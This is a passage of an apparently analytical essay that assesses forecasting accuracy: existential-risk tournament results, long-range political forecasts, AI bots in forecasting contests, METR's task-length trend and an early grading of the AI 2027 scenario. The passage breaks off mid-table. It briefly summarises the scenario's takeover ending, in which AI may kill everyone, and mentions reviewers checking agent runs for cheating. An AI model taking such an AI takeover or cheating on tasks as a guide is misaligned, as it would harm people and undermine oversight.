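The tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 169 participants and 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects. Some questions would resolve within about two years and others not until 2100. Some participants were superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments, mostly on short-range questions. The others were experts on particular dangers or on existential risk in general.

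Participants could earn money for accurate forecasts and for persuasive arguments. Forecasts about 2100 cannot be checked yet, so the Forecasting Research Institute also rewarded people for predicting what other participants would forecast. The Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that those who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. But that score measures how well people predict others' opinions, and those opinions may be wrong.

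In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the median expert gave a 20 percent chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 percent chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent. The two groups differed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Four months of discussion hardly changed these differences.

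These medians describe people who chose to take part and were not typical of their fields. According to figures from the full report that readers quoted under the announcement, about 42 percent of the experts and 9 percent of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup. Many members of that movement are worried about AI. About half the experts dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

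### Accuracy on the first 38 questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

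Individual participants did not beat the no-change baseline or one that continued the current trend. The Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. On such questions, a forecaster can do only slightly better than the baseline and can easily do worse by expecting too much to happen.

Combining forecasts helped much more than choosing between experts and superforecasters. Taking the median of participants' answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move a typical participant to about the 84th percentile. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change baseline, but none that they beat a forecast that trends would continue.

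Both groups underestimated AI progress, as forecasters also did in year-ahead surveys. The table shows the probabilities the two groups gave in 2022 to the actual outcomes on three language-model benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
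| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but the results are not independent, because they all depended on the rapid improvement of large language models. If they were independent, multiplying the ratios between the two columns would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. Treated as a single piece of evidence, they only favour the experts' forecasts by somewhere between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

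The experts' lead on AI may also reflect a general tendency to expect faster change. In climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. A group's ranking can therefore depend on which subjects the organisers include. The experts came from different fields, so these results don't show that the same people were too optimistic about technology in general.

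### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about 2100

The Institute compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate participants were about as likely as the least accurate to expect disaster.

This result compares forecasters' short-range accuracy with their opinions about 2100. To learn whether short-range skill carries over, we would have to compare their short-range accuracy with their long-range accuracy, which nobody can do until the long-range questions resolve. Until then, we can't use short-range scores to decide whose view of 2100 to prefer.

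A zero correlation is possible even if skill carries over perfectly. Suppose the best available estimate of some risk is 5 percent, and the accurate forecasters all give that figure while the inaccurate ones are split evenly between 1 percent and 9 percent. Both groups average 5 percent, so accuracy has no correlation with the size of the estimate, even though the accurate forecasters are right about both the near and the distant future.

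A strong correlation between forecasters' accuracy over three years and their beliefs about 2100 would not prove that short-range accuracy carries over to long-range forecasts. If the accurate forecasters mostly gave low estimates of risk, they might have better judgement, or they might share a habit of expecting little to change. That habit produces good scores over three years but could fail over 80.

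The short-run questions were also poorly suited to separating the two sides. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most convinced of AI risk made particularly extreme long-range forecasts, but not short-range ones. A passage that readers quoted from the full report describes surprisingly high agreement between those most and least concerned about AI on 45 shorter-run indicators. When two groups make the same forecast for 2024, the outcome gives no reason to prefer either group's forecast for 2100, just as a one-month test could not separate the two sunspot models.

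The sample was too small to rule out a modest correlation between accuracy and beliefs about 2100. With 169 people, a correlation near zero has a 95 percent margin of about 0.15 either way, and dropouts would make it wider. Luck in the accuracy scores also weakens the measured correlation. If lasting skill explained 30 percent of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and beliefs would appear as about 0.16 (0.3 × √0.3).

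Most participants were also of similar ability, as the gap between them and the public suggests. A study of forecasters ranging from very poor to excellent might find a relationship that does not show up among 169 fairly good ones. However, decision-makers usually have to choose between good forecasters who disagree, so a relationship that appears only in a wider population would not help them much.

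The long-run estimates may be unreliable too. According to a reader of the report, the public's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the Institute asked for odds instead of a percentage. An Institute employee expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, who had thought more about the subject or were more used to probabilities, but nobody had measured it in those groups. If people's answers depend that much on the wording of the question, they will correlate only weakly with anything else.

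More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, when the Institute will be able to compare the same people's accuracy at about two and eight years. It plans another comparison in 2050. One question for 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), extending track-record methods to long-range questions "remains an open problem".

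### Twenty-five-year forecasts with known outcomes

Few long-range forecasts from the past can be scored. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that many were too vague, and that the data needed to check a forecast may no longer exist decades later. A rare exception is a set of political forecasts that Philip Tetlock, one of the researchers behind the 2022 tournament, collected in 1988 and 1997. The last forecast period ended in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) analysed the forecasts in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*.

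In 1988 and 1997, participants estimated the probability that each country on a list would declare itself a nuclear power and confirm it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 participants also estimated the chance that various borders would change. Thirteen people took part in 1988, four of them experts on nuclear weapons. Of the 34 who took part in 1997, 11 were nuclear experts and nine were experts on borders and secession. The others were well-educated generalists.

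Tetlock and colleagues used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a 90 percent forecast for an event that happens scores 0.01. The average Brier score is a mean squared error, so it can be converted to the usual skill score. The baseline below always predicts the overall frequency of the event, which nobody could have known in advance.

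| Subject | Forecasters | Average Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Experts | 0.034 | 0.56 |
| Nuclear weapons | Generalists | 0.057 | 0.25 |
| Borders | Experts | 0.097 | 0.24 |
| Borders | Generalists | 0.092 | 0.28 |

Experts predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists did, but they had no such advantage in predicting border changes. When nuclear experts gave a country more than a 50 percent chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for generalists, so their advantage did not come just from raising the alarm more often. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that nuclear experts had firmer principles to work from, because the engineering needed for a bomb is much better understood than the politics behind border changes.

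Errors increased with lead time, about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. The nuclear experts' average Brier score rose from 0.02 at five years to 0.05 at 25. A baseline that always predicted the observed frequency for each lead time would have scored about 0.02 at five years and 0.10 at 25. Its error rose faster because only one of the 42 five-year questions ended with a new nuclear power, compared with five of the 42 questions at 25 years. The experts therefore had little measurable advantage over the baseline at five years but half its error at 25, so a test limited to five years would have missed most of their skill.

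Tetlock and colleagues suggest that accuracy declines more slowly for forecasters who do well early on. This pattern would support the idea that short-range skill carries over to long-range forecasts, but the study's design partly guarantees it. The forecasts were cumulative, so anyone in 1997 who thought Pakistan would probably go nuclear within five years had to give at least the same probability for 10 and 25 years. Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and that one correct judgement improved the person's score at all three lead times.

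The nuclear results rest on three events: the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998 and North Korea's first test in 2006. The statistical comparison treats 126 combinations of country, year and lead time as separate cases, which greatly overstates the independent evidence. Tetlock and colleagues checked whether a different history would have changed the result. If Iran had become a nuclear power, the experts' lead would have grown slightly. If weapons had also spread to Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya, the lead would have shrunk but not disappeared.

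Tetlock and colleagues also favoured the forecasters by choosing variables that change slowly, to give long-range forecasting "a sporting chance", and they warn against sweeping conclusions. The task was harder in other ways, because participants spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points, so 65 percent of answers were zero. The study is good evidence that some people can forecast some political events 25 years ahead. It does not estimate how common such events are, and AI progress, unlike the variables in the study, has not been slow.

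### Forecasts of nuclear war over a century

In 1997 the same participants estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The nuclear experts gave lower probabilities than the generalists for the first 25 years, but the two groups nearly agreed about the next century.

| Period from 1997 | Nuclear experts | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
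| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No such attack happened by 2022, so the experts have the better record. But the forecasts for 2097 are almost the same, so that record does not help anyone choose between them. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, the two groups had similar records but different forecasts for 2100.

The experts' better scores also depend on the fact that no nuclear war began before 2007. If one had, their average Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the generalists' 0.73. Even if the true risk over the 25 years had been the generalists' 18 percent, there would have been an 82 percent chance that no attack occurred and the experts still scored better.

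Researchers can check whether a long-range forecast is consistent with a shorter one without waiting for the outcome. If the chance of an event in one period is *f*, and it stays the same in each of *T* independent periods, the chance of at least one event is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵀ

If the risk is constant, the experts' 11 percent over 25 years implies 1 − 0.89⁴, or 37 percent, over a century, close to the 40 percent they gave. The generalists' 18 percent implies 55 percent, well above their 42 percent. The generalists may have expected the risk to fall, or they may have made the common error of failing to add up the risk over time. A forecast that passes this check can still be wrong, because the 25-year estimate and the assumption of constant risk may both be wrong.

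Tetlock and colleagues also fitted a curve to the growth of errors over 25 years and extended it to 100. On that curve, nuclear experts would still do better after a century than someone who answered 50 percent to every question, while border forecasts would do no better than that just after 50 years. Always answering 50 percent is a weak baseline for rare events. It gives a Brier score of 0.25, whereas answering zero to every 25-year nuclear question would have scored about 0.12. The projection also assumes that errors keep growing along the same curve, which a long-range test would have to establish.

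### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now compete with the best human forecasters, but only over a few months. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a regular contest between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. For a yes-or-no question where the event happens, the bots' score is:

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

If the bots gave 60 percent and the professionals 66 percent, the bots would score −9.5. An average of zero means the teams are equally good.

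Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the bots' average score against the professionals was −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The first score means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18 percent less probability than the professionals did, and the last means they gave it almost the same probability. The summer difference was far from statistically significant, though four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

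AI systems have also done well in other contests. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that they held five of the top ten places in the Summer Metaculus Cup on 20 August 2026, and AFP reported in October that AI systems had finished first and second. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* described a similar result on the Institute's own test.

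Combining many forecasts did not always help the bots. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots averaged −12.08, much worse than the ten best. The median forecast worked well in the 2022 tournament, where participants had similar ability, but adding many weak forecasters can make a group's forecast worse.

All of these Metaculus results come from short-range forecasts. The spring contest opened on 7 January 2026 and its questions resolved by the end of May, so every forecast looked less than five months ahead. Typical questions in Metaculus' analysis of that season included how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. The professionals and bots answered the same 99 questions, and Metaculus had chosen both teams for their accuracy on questions of this kind.

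No AI system has a scored record of long-range forecasts, and such a record will be hard to build. The contest series began only in 2024, and developers can change a bot's model or instructions even during a season. By the time a ten-year forecast resolves, the system that made it will probably have been out of use for most of the decade.

Some of the instructions are also tailored to short-range questions. Metaculus tells its own bots in their prompt that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome" because the world usually changes slowly. That advice is sensible for a contest in which 67 percent of the yes-or-no questions resolved as no. A four-month contest cannot measure whether it improves or distorts a forecast of AI in 2040.

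## Forecasts of AI benchmark scores and task length

Forecasts in surveys about AI progress are usually for about a year ahead, further than those in contests between professional forecasters and bots. Forecasters can predict much further ahead by extending the trend in METR's task-length horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that a model completes half the time.

### A survey about 2025

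Around the beginning of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. The research organisation Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses, most of which came through AI Digest's newsletter and X posts. About three quarters of respondents reported some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

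The table compares the median forecasts with the outcomes. On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the code a model starts with and 1 is a human expert's score.

| Measure | Value when forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
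| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecast was too low on four of the five benchmarks, but only slightly on two of them. Across the four benchmarks with percentage scores, it has a skill score of 0.88 relative to a forecast of no change, which is an easy baseline to beat when scores are rising this fast. On SWE-bench Verified, where the score rose least, the median forecast missed by 7 points and a forecast of no change would have missed by 9. Continuing the trend would be a harder baseline to beat, and individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament did not beat it.

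The largest benchmark error was on Cybench. Some respondents based their forecasts on how hard the tasks were instead of extending the existing trend. Many also expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, because these would suggest their models could carry out cyberattacks. On SWE-bench Verified, some expected scores to climb quickly towards a ceiling near 90 percent, which did not happen. The close match on RE-Bench is uncertain because the outcome comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven problems. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher.

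Forecasts of AI's effects outside the benchmarks were worse. The median revenue forecast was just over half of actual revenue, partly because the survey's starting figure for OpenAI dated from August 2024. But even if respondents had known the true total at the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion, and expected it to triple, they would have forecast only $19 billion. They also expected public concern to rise fivefold, when a forecast of no change would have been much more accurate.

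The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the dangers from its models. The median respondent gave a 60 percent chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65 percent for model autonomy and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50 percent every time, but three decisions by one company are very little evidence.

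Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted faster benchmark progress than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate. As in the 2022 tournament, short-range accuracy does little to help choose between people's long-range views. Benchmark results alone also could not settle disagreements about when much stronger AI will arrive. Epoch AI notes that people can agree about future benchmark scores and still disagree about that timing, because they disagree about how much benchmarks matter.

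### How METR measures task length

METR's measure puts models of very different ability on one scale, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times, or an estimate where METR has no reliable times.

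METR then has each AI model attempt every task six times, using software that gives the model access to tools. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. To turn the results into a horizon, METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, which can be written as:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is 50 percent. If *h* is four hours and β is 1, the model should succeed on 80 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of 16-hour tasks.

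Finally, METR plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates and fits an exponential trend. If the doubling time is *d* months, the horizon after *m* months is:

horizon = starting horizon × 2^(*m*/*d*)

Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the time-horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They estimated a horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They said growth might have sped up in 2024.

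A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and models usually finish them much faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and a model may succeed consistently on some and fail consistently on others. METR reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, and an experienced employee might do the same work much faster.

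### How a new set of tasks changed the trend

In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and switched to different testing software. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares the doubling times before and after these changes. The table gives them in days, with 95 percent intervals where METR published them.

| Models included | Original version | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 197 |
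| Since 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The doubling time of 196 days, which METR rounds to seven months, hardly changed, partly because the revised trend still uses the original estimates for the three oldest models. The recent trend became noticeably steeper. GPT-5's horizon was about 26 times that of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the original tasks and 61 times on the new set, although neither model had changed. METR attributes most of the change to the tasks, which probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. A forecast can therefore gain or lose accuracy when METR revises the scale, as sunspot forecasts did in 2015.

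The estimated doubling time also depends on the period measured. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put it at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Greenblatt had earlier seen fairly good arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a horizon of eight hours by August, but GPT-5 fell far short of that. Three months later, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of nearly five hours, and METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell to about three months.

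### Two doubling times from the same starting point

A small difference in doubling time hardly matters over a few months but changes a long-range forecast by more than a year. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, or 4.8 hours. Suppose a forecaster wants to know when models will reach a working month, about 167 hours. That is 5.1 doublings away:

log₂(167 / 4.8) = 5.1

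Reaching it takes 36 months at a seven-month doubling time and 20 months at a four-month doubling time. After six months, the horizon would be 8.7 hours on the first trend and 13.6 hours on the second. Both fall within METR's 95 percent interval for Opus 4.5, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One new measurement with that much uncertainty could not show which trend was right.

The gap between the forecasts from the two sunspot models with different decay rates eventually shrank. The ratio between the two AI forecasts instead doubles about every nine months for as long as both trends continue.

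Uncertainty about the starting point matters about as much as the slope. The table shows the same calculation starting from the bottom, middle and top of the interval for Opus 4.5.

| Starting horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | Months at a seven-month doubling | Months at a four-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 hours | 6.5 | 46 | 26 |
| 4.8 hours | 5.1 | 36 | 20 |
| 20.4 hours | 3.0 | 21 | 12 |

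The forecast date for month-long tasks also depends on the required success rate. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80 percent success were about one-fifth as long as those at 50 percent. Requiring 80 percent instead of 50 therefore delays the date by about 2.3 doublings, or about 16 months on the slower trend and nine on the faster one.

Fitting a trend to many models estimates the slope more precisely than the interval for a single model suggests. If METR overestimates the human time for every task by the same proportion, all the horizons are too long but the doubling time is unaffected. In version 1.1, the interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which includes four months and excludes seven. METR warns, however, that its intervals describe how results would vary with an entirely different draw of tasks, so they are a poor guide to how much results should change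 when only some of the tasks are updated.

### Cotra's forecast for 2026

The researcher Ajeya Cotra came third in the 2025 survey and then predicted the longest horizon METR would measure by the end of 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and that Cotra raised this to a median of 24 because growth might have sped up. The 20th percentile was 15 hours and the 80th was 40.

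Cotra published these forecasts on 14 January but by 5 March had called them much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure them.

The 12-hour estimate was very imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower bound equals METR's version 1.1 estimate for Opus 4.5, so the measurement alone was weak evidence of a jump. Cotra also relied on results for individual tasks. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. Other AI agents had written a web browser and a compiler, projects that would take one person weeks or months.

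By then METR was running out of difficult tasks. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, its curve crosses 50 percent near or beyond the end of the data, so the horizon depends heavily on the curve's assumed shape. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, calls even the enlarged set nearly saturated. METR had human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

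METR published new results with much longer tasks in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The same report gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

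If a work week means a horizon of about 40 hours, Cotra's January median was too low, though the outcome so far is at the 80th percentile of that forecast. Cotra's revised forecast of more than 100 hours looks too high. Even if the horizon kept growing at the reported rate until the end of December, it would reach only about 50 hours. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks again, but it suggests that Cotra overcorrected after one surprising and imprecise result.

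Cotra's forecast of a more distant milestone changed much less. In January, Cotra gave a 10 percent chance that AI would fully automate AI research, including choosing the ideas, by the end of 2026. Other forecasters thought this was a bit high, but in March Cotra still thought 10 percent was about right. Research also requires judgement and creativity, which a time horizon on software tasks does not measure directly.

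### Checking the trend against later models

METR tested its trend informally during 2025 by measuring new models, and reported that they improved at a rate consistent with the earlier data. Its published estimates can also be used for a rough test of the trend at different lead times. The table starts from the 60-minute horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, as given in version 1.1. It projects that horizon forward at each of the two doubling times and compares the projections with METR's measurements of later models, in minutes.

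| Model | Months later | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling | METR's estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2 | 73 | 85 | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 98 | 143 | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 146 | 285 | 320 (170–729) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 | 178 | 404 | 720 (318–3,960) |

Both trends were too low every time. With errors measured in doublings, the seven-month trend has a skill score of about 0.7 relative to a forecast of no change, and the four-month trend scores about 0.9. The seven-month forecast is below the interval in every row, while the four-month forecast is always inside it.

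The result was less clear on the original tasks, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 56 minutes and both trends stayed inside METR's intervals for the next three models in the table. The evidence against the seven-month trend over the first nine months appeared only when METR revised the scale in January 2026. The four rows are also far from independent, since they share a starting point and most of their tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's interval runs from 32 to 106 minutes.

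By November 2026, 21 months after the starting point, the two trends were much further apart. The seven-month trend gives eight hours and the four-month trend gives 38, close to the reported work week. This gives some support to exponential growth in general, but a forecaster in early 2025 had to choose a growth rate, and the main result in the paper by Kwa and colleagues would have given a forecast about five times too low. The faster rate was already a recognised possibility, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) mentioned a possible four-month doubling time during 2024.

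### How well the trend holds up

The trend has held from 2019 to 2026 despite large changes in how companies build and train models. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. METR also found similar exponential trends in other areas of work, although the horizons differed widely.

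The slope does not depend much on METR's estimates of how long the tasks take people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated it with allowances for failed human attempts and for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons were less stable, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. The slope could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more capable people, because it would then underestimate the length of those tasks by more than it did for the easier ones.

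A good exponential fit so far does not show that exponential growth will continue, because there may be a ceiling that models have not yet approached. METR calls a logistic curve, which levels off at a ceiling, a poor fit because growth has not slowed. But METR also notes that the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, and that at that stage small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling.

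The task-length scale may be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between about two and 30 minutes, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

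This could explain part of the apparent acceleration since 2023. In version 1.1, the first GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two years later, had one of 60 minutes, so the leading models crossed the easy stretch in that period. The easy stretch cannot explain why horizons then rose to 320 minutes with Opus 4.5 in the next nine months, because Fithian found a nearly steady rise in difficulty on that part of the scale.

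It is uncertain whether the faster growth extends beyond tasks with clear answers. In another analysis, Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. Companies have focused on these subjects, and computers can check the answers, which makes it easier to train models by rewarding correct ones. Epoch AI did not find the same acceleration on a fourth measure, but it had too little earlier data to be confident.

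### From test tasks to real work

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear criteria for success, unlike much real work. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks for "messiness", meaning features that make them more like real work, and found that models did worse on the messier ones. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that these results deserved more attention than the main trend, because no model in the original data succeeded on more than 30 percent of the messier half. That figure describes older models, and performance can be lower on messier tasks but still improve at the same rate as on the others.

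METR's November 2026 tests included work that depends more on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of these tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and no model met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

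*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's scale with records of AI use inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models and an 80 percent success rate, METR's scale implied horizons 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's records and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the trend predicts.

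The gap is large enough to matter, but its exact size is uncertain. Naam estimated these models' horizons from a broader index of benchmark scores rather than using METR's direct measurements. The 80 percent threshold adds uncertainty too, because if a quarter of a company's requests are impossible or too vague to complete, even a perfect model will never reach it, however short the tasks are. The difference in growth is a bigger problem for long-range forecasts. If real work were always 33 times harder on this scale, progress on it would lag by about five doublings, or 20 months at a four-month doubling time. If performance on real work also improves more slowly, the lag will keep growing.

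Cotra doubts that the horizon will remain meaningful for tasks longer than a few weeks. One person has to hold a one-hour debugging problem in mind all at once, but a team can divide most month-long projects into smaller pieces. METR does not count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, and many years-long software projects may be closer to a collection of short problems than to a single long task. If so, a model that reliably does 80-hour tasks might manage much larger projects by dividing them among copies of itself, and measured horizons could rise suddenly.

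Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a project well requires understanding all of it. Planning a six-month project so precisely that nobody else needs that understanding might take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring how long a task would take a large team, rather than one person working alone. The two measures have been very similar for tasks of up to about 20 hours, so METR's results on those tasks give little indication of which measure will better predict progress on tasks that take months.

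## The AI 2027 scenario graded against events

Simply extending METR's trend leaves out the possibility that AI systems will speed up AI research. In April 2025 a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which that speed-up leads to superintelligence by the end of 2027. The group has since graded the scenario's early predictions and revised its forecast dates several times, both earlier and later.

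### What the scenario predicted

The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that builds AI agents mainly to speed up its own research. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, two of the scenario's authors, summarise its main steps in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). The agents of 2025 are impressive but unreliable. By the end of 2026, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast. During 2027, the company goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. In the ending, as the pseudonymous physicist titotal summarises it in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025), AI automates the whole economy within a year or two, and government policy determines whether it then kills everyone.

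The AI 2027 scenario depicts something like its authors' mode, the single most likely outcome, according to a footnote on its front page quoted in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*. Their medians were later because they also gave some weight to dates decades away, so they did not think superintelligence was more likely than not by 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) reports that when the scenario was published, Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. It defines AGI as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

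Kokotajlo's record was part of the case for taking the scenario seriously. In 2021 he wrote a similar story about the years to 2026, and Scott Alexander judged in *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that it read like a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the next four years. Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, so his assessment was not independent. Kokotajlo considers *AI 2027* the more speculative of the two. The earlier story extended ordinary AI progress, while *AI 2027* does so for about two years and then has AI take over AI research.

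AI 2027 made predictions about benchmark scores, company revenue and valuations, computing power and task length that could be checked within a year. The scenario's conclusion depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, which is much harder to measure. A randomised trial by METR found that open-source developers took longer on tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. Anthropic's technical staff later reported that AI sped up their coding by a median factor of two. Lifland and Kokotajlo think that even a true doubling of coding speed would speed up research as a whole by much less, because experiments also need computing power.

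### How the authors graded 2025

Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress on the measurable predictions had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. In its simplest form, the pace on one measure is:

pace = time the scenario took to reach a level / time it really took

OpenAI's valuation, for example, was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025 and $500 billion six months later, in October. The scenario's leading company reached $500 billion in June, after two months, so the actual pace was 2/6, or about 0.33, of the scenario's. The table compares this with other measures. The first two ratios are calculated from Lifland and Kokotajlo's figures, and the two for task length are their own.

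| Measure | Scenario | Actual | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
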